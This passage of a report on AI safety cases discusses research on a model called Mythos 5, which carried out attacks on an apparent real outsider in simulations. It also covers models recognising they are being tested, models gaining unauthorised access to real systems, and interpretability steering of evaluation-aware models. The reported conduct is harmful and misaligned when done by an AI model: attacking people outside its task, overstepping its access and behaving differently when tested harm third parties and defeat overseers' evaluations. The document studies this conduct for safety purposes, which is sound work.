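Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the causes of the model's attack in simulations with no internet connection. As a causal intervention, they restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, edited to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. But as they added more evidence, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A model's answers about what is acceptable are therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

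The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Better training could explain the improvement, but the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

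XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious and say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from each cause.

For test recognition alone to explain the fall in the attack rate to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. This rough calculation assumes that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and that Mythos 5.1 would otherwise attack as often as Mythos 5. Such a high recognition rate is not impossible, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

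A model that recognises a simulation may also do things that it would not do to real people, which would bias the result in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted the last step in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that the results from its software tools were fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would have done on the real internet.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. These cases support the recommendation by Järviniemi and colleagues to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

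Another of their findings is relevant to METR's reason for rating the risk low. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the reasons given in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, not the harm the attack would cause. A more capable model with the same tendencies would overcome more of those obstacles.

### Proposals for structuring and weighing the argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) proposes one safety case structure for both narrow and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and ethical parts of the argument with the technical ones. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which judges risk in the context of a particular use.

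The last requirement restores some of what general-purpose models lack, but mainly for users with a known purpose. If the shuttle firm has a model write the code for its emergency brake, the firm can test the code and prove properties of it without making any claim about the model. If the firm lets the model advise the remote operator during an emergency, it has to argue that the model behaves safely, but only in that role. The model's developer has to consider everyone else's uses as well.

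*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of how far to believe a single inability argument, the one about cyberattacks. It also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. The BIG argument helps a developer decide what a safety case must cover, and this paper's approach complements it by helping the developer find the case's weakest parts. Test recognition would be a difficult defeater under either approach, because it casts doubt on many of a case's behavioural tests at once.

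### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. As a model processes an input, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the model has recognised that it is being tested, even if its written reasoning does not mention a test. But this evidence is still observational, and the classifier may instead have learned to detect something that accompanies recognition, such as the artificial wording of many tests.

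Changing a model's activations gives better evidence about causes. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add harmless annotations to its code more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they altered its activations to suppress its recognition of tests, the model behaved as it did in ordinary use, even if the input contained a sign that it was being tested.

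The experiment worked on a model whose behaviour the researchers had designed, so they knew what result to look for. In another model, the same alteration might disturb abilities unrelated to recognising tests, or the model might have a second way of recognising them. Finding no harmful mechanism also would not show that none exists.

Even so, such an intervention could help explain why Mythos 5.1 did so much better than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.1's attack rate stayed near 0.3% when its recognition of the test was suppressed, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the rate rose towards 60% and the model otherwise worked normally, its good result would have come mostly from recognising the test.
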